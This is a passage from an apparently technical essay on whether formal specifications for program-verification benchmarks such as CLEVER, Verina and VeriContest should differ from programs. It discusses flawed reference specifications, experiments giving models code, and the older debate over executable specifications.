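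A specification can closely resemble a program. Thakur and colleagues' reference specification for the Fibonacci numbers gives the first two numbers and the rule that each later number is the sum of the previous two. A program would follow the same rule, but the specification is written in a form that Lean cannot run. They left out a problem about MD5, a standard checksum, after noting that its specification would have to describe the exact computation.

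Rewriting a specification to hide the program can also introduce mistakes. In one CLEVER problem, a function must return true exactly when a list reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most `w`. When the specification stated this as a single "if and only if", GPT-4o copied the condition into its program and easily proved the result correct. Thakur and colleagues present a version with four separate clauses as the remedy:

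1. If the result is true, the list reads the same in both directions.
2. If the result is true, the sum is at most `w`.
3. If the list does not read the same in both directions, the result is false.
4. If the sum is more than `w`, the result is false.

GPT-4o then wrote its own test for the list and failed to prove the program correct. The third clause is logically equivalent to the first, and the fourth to the second. None of them requires the result to be true, so a program that always returns false satisfies all four. The original specification was right, and its printed replacement is too loose.

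### Giving models the code

Ye and colleagues tested whether models write better specifications when they have a program to work from. They gave three models the reference code along with the usual description. In other versions of the test, they supplied model-written code, or a model's summary of what the code does without implementation details. The table gives the percentage of correct specifications.

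| Added to the description | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.0 | 42.6 | 45.0 |
| Reference code | 50.6 | 43.9 | 43.3 |
| Model-written code | 50.7 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| Summary of reference code | 53.2 | 43.9 | 37.3 |
| Summary of model-written code | 52.6 | 41.8 | 37.4 |

The reference code made almost no difference, changing o4-mini's result by less than one task out of 189. The code was correct and already compiled in Lean, so copying it would have given the model a correct postcondition for every task with a single right output. Ye and colleagues inspected the results and found no evidence that models had copied it. They suggest that models didn't do so because developers rarely use code as a specification and because the prompt asked for constraints on behaviour. They add that implementation details may distract a model from what the specification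 should require.

Summaries helped o4-mini slightly but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by almost 8 points. Ye and colleagues note that a detailed summary can be more confusing than the code.

A working Lean program did not help the models even with notation, where there was room for improvement, since about 23% of o4-mini's postconditions did not compile. Perhaps this is because the models wrote their specifications with quantifiers and logical connectives, which the programs rarely contain.

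Models in the experiment did not reuse the program as a specification, but they may have been able to. Ye and colleagues did not try a prompt that invited them to do so. Such a prompt would be a simple way to measure how much of the gap on Verina comes from how models interpret the request for a specification.

### When the condition is easier than the program

As with the longest increasing subsequence, stating what counts as a right answer can be easier than computing one. Factoring is a more extreme case. A specification for splitting a number `n` into two factors `p` and `q` only has to require that both be greater than 1 and that `p × q = n`. Checking an answer takes one multiplication. A program that tries every divisor is also short, but it would never finish in practice on a number with hundreds of digits.

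The polynomial problem in CLEVER is similar. Its specification mainly requires the polynomial's value at the result to be within a millionth of zero. Thakur and colleagues' sample program uses Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess, but the version they print has a bug. It stops as soon as the value is less than a millionth, even if the value is far below zero. For the polynomial `x − 2`, it starts at 1, where the value is −1, and returns 1 instead of continuing to 2. The specification rejects that answer, but a specification copied from the program would require it.

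But a condition that is easy to state in English can still be written incorrectly in logic. In another CLEVER problem, the task is to find the `n`th number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number. The first few are 2, 3, 5 and 13. The printed reference requires the result to be such a number and to have exactly one set of `n − 1` smaller ones. For `n = 3`, this correctly picks out 5, because {2, 3} is the only possible set. For `n = 1`, the set has to be empty, and there is always exactly one empty set, so the reference accepts 3, 5 or 13, although the right answer is 2.

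### The older debate over executable specifications

Formal methods researchers debated whether specifications should be programs decades before language models could write either. Hayes and Jones argued in 1989 that specifications should generally not be executable, and Fuchs (1992) replied in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*. Hayes and Jones thought that a language a computer can run limits what a specification can express. They also warned that programmers might copy the specification's algorithm, and that an executable specification might produce one particular result where several should be allowed. This last objection is also the first exception to the shortcut.

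Fuchs considered incorrect software a more serious problem than any limit on expression. If users can run a specification, they can find out early whether it describes what they wanted. He also argued that the choice was less stark than Hayes and Jones supposed, and rewrote their examples in a logic programming language, in which a program states conditions and the computer searches for values that meet them.

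Hayes and Jones, for example, specified sorting with two conditions, that the output be a rearrangement of the input and that it be in order. Fuchs's version has the same two conditions, and a computer can run it without a sorting algorithm by trying rearrangements until one is in order. This is too slow for long lists, since even 20 different elements have more than two quintillion arrangements.

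Fuchs's version of the specification for the greatest common divisor of two numbers requires a number that divides both, such that no larger number does. To make the search end, he had to add that it need not go beyond the first of the two numbers. The specification does not include Euclid's algorithm, the standard fast method. *agile specifications* (2009) later suggested that advances over the previous twenty years might make it possible to run programs that mix ordinary code with logical statements.

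Fuchs's examples weaken the contrast between specifications and programs. His sorting specification is a program, but it is simple enough to check by eye and does not depend on any efficient method. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* explains why the distinction is still useful. A specification corresponds to a set of possible programs, and code is one member of that set. By this definition, even `y = f(x)` is a specification, because it fixes the output and leaves open how to compute it. Similarly, a postcondition can define the right output by trying every arrangement, and a fast sorting program can still satisfy it.

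### What the gap measures

When every valid input has one right output, a model that can write a correct program can already define the right outputs. Low postcondition scores on such tasks must therefore have a cause other than an inability to define those outputs. Benchmarks require specifications that describe the output independently of any program, and part of the gap between coding and specification scores reflects how well models write specifications of that kind.

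This counts against the broadest form of the reasoning view, because when there is only one right answer, a correct program also describes every right answer. It is consistent with a narrower form, in which the difficulty lies in finding separate properties that together allow only the right answer, and with the scarcity view.

A specification written independently of the program is still worth asking for. Verification is most useful when the two are unlikely to share a mistake, and a specification copied from the program shares all of its mistakes. A slow, simple program written separately from the fast one would keep much of the benefit, and it might be easier for models to write than a list of logical conditions.

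In VeriContest, the potential gain is large. GPT-5.5 failed 25 problems when it wrote code, so its programs define the right output for at least 889 of the 914 problems with one expected answer, or 88% of the whole benchmark. Its specification score was 57%. To close that gap, GPT-5.5 would also have to write every precondition correctly and translate its programs into Verus without error, so the realistic gain is smaller. Nobody has measured it.
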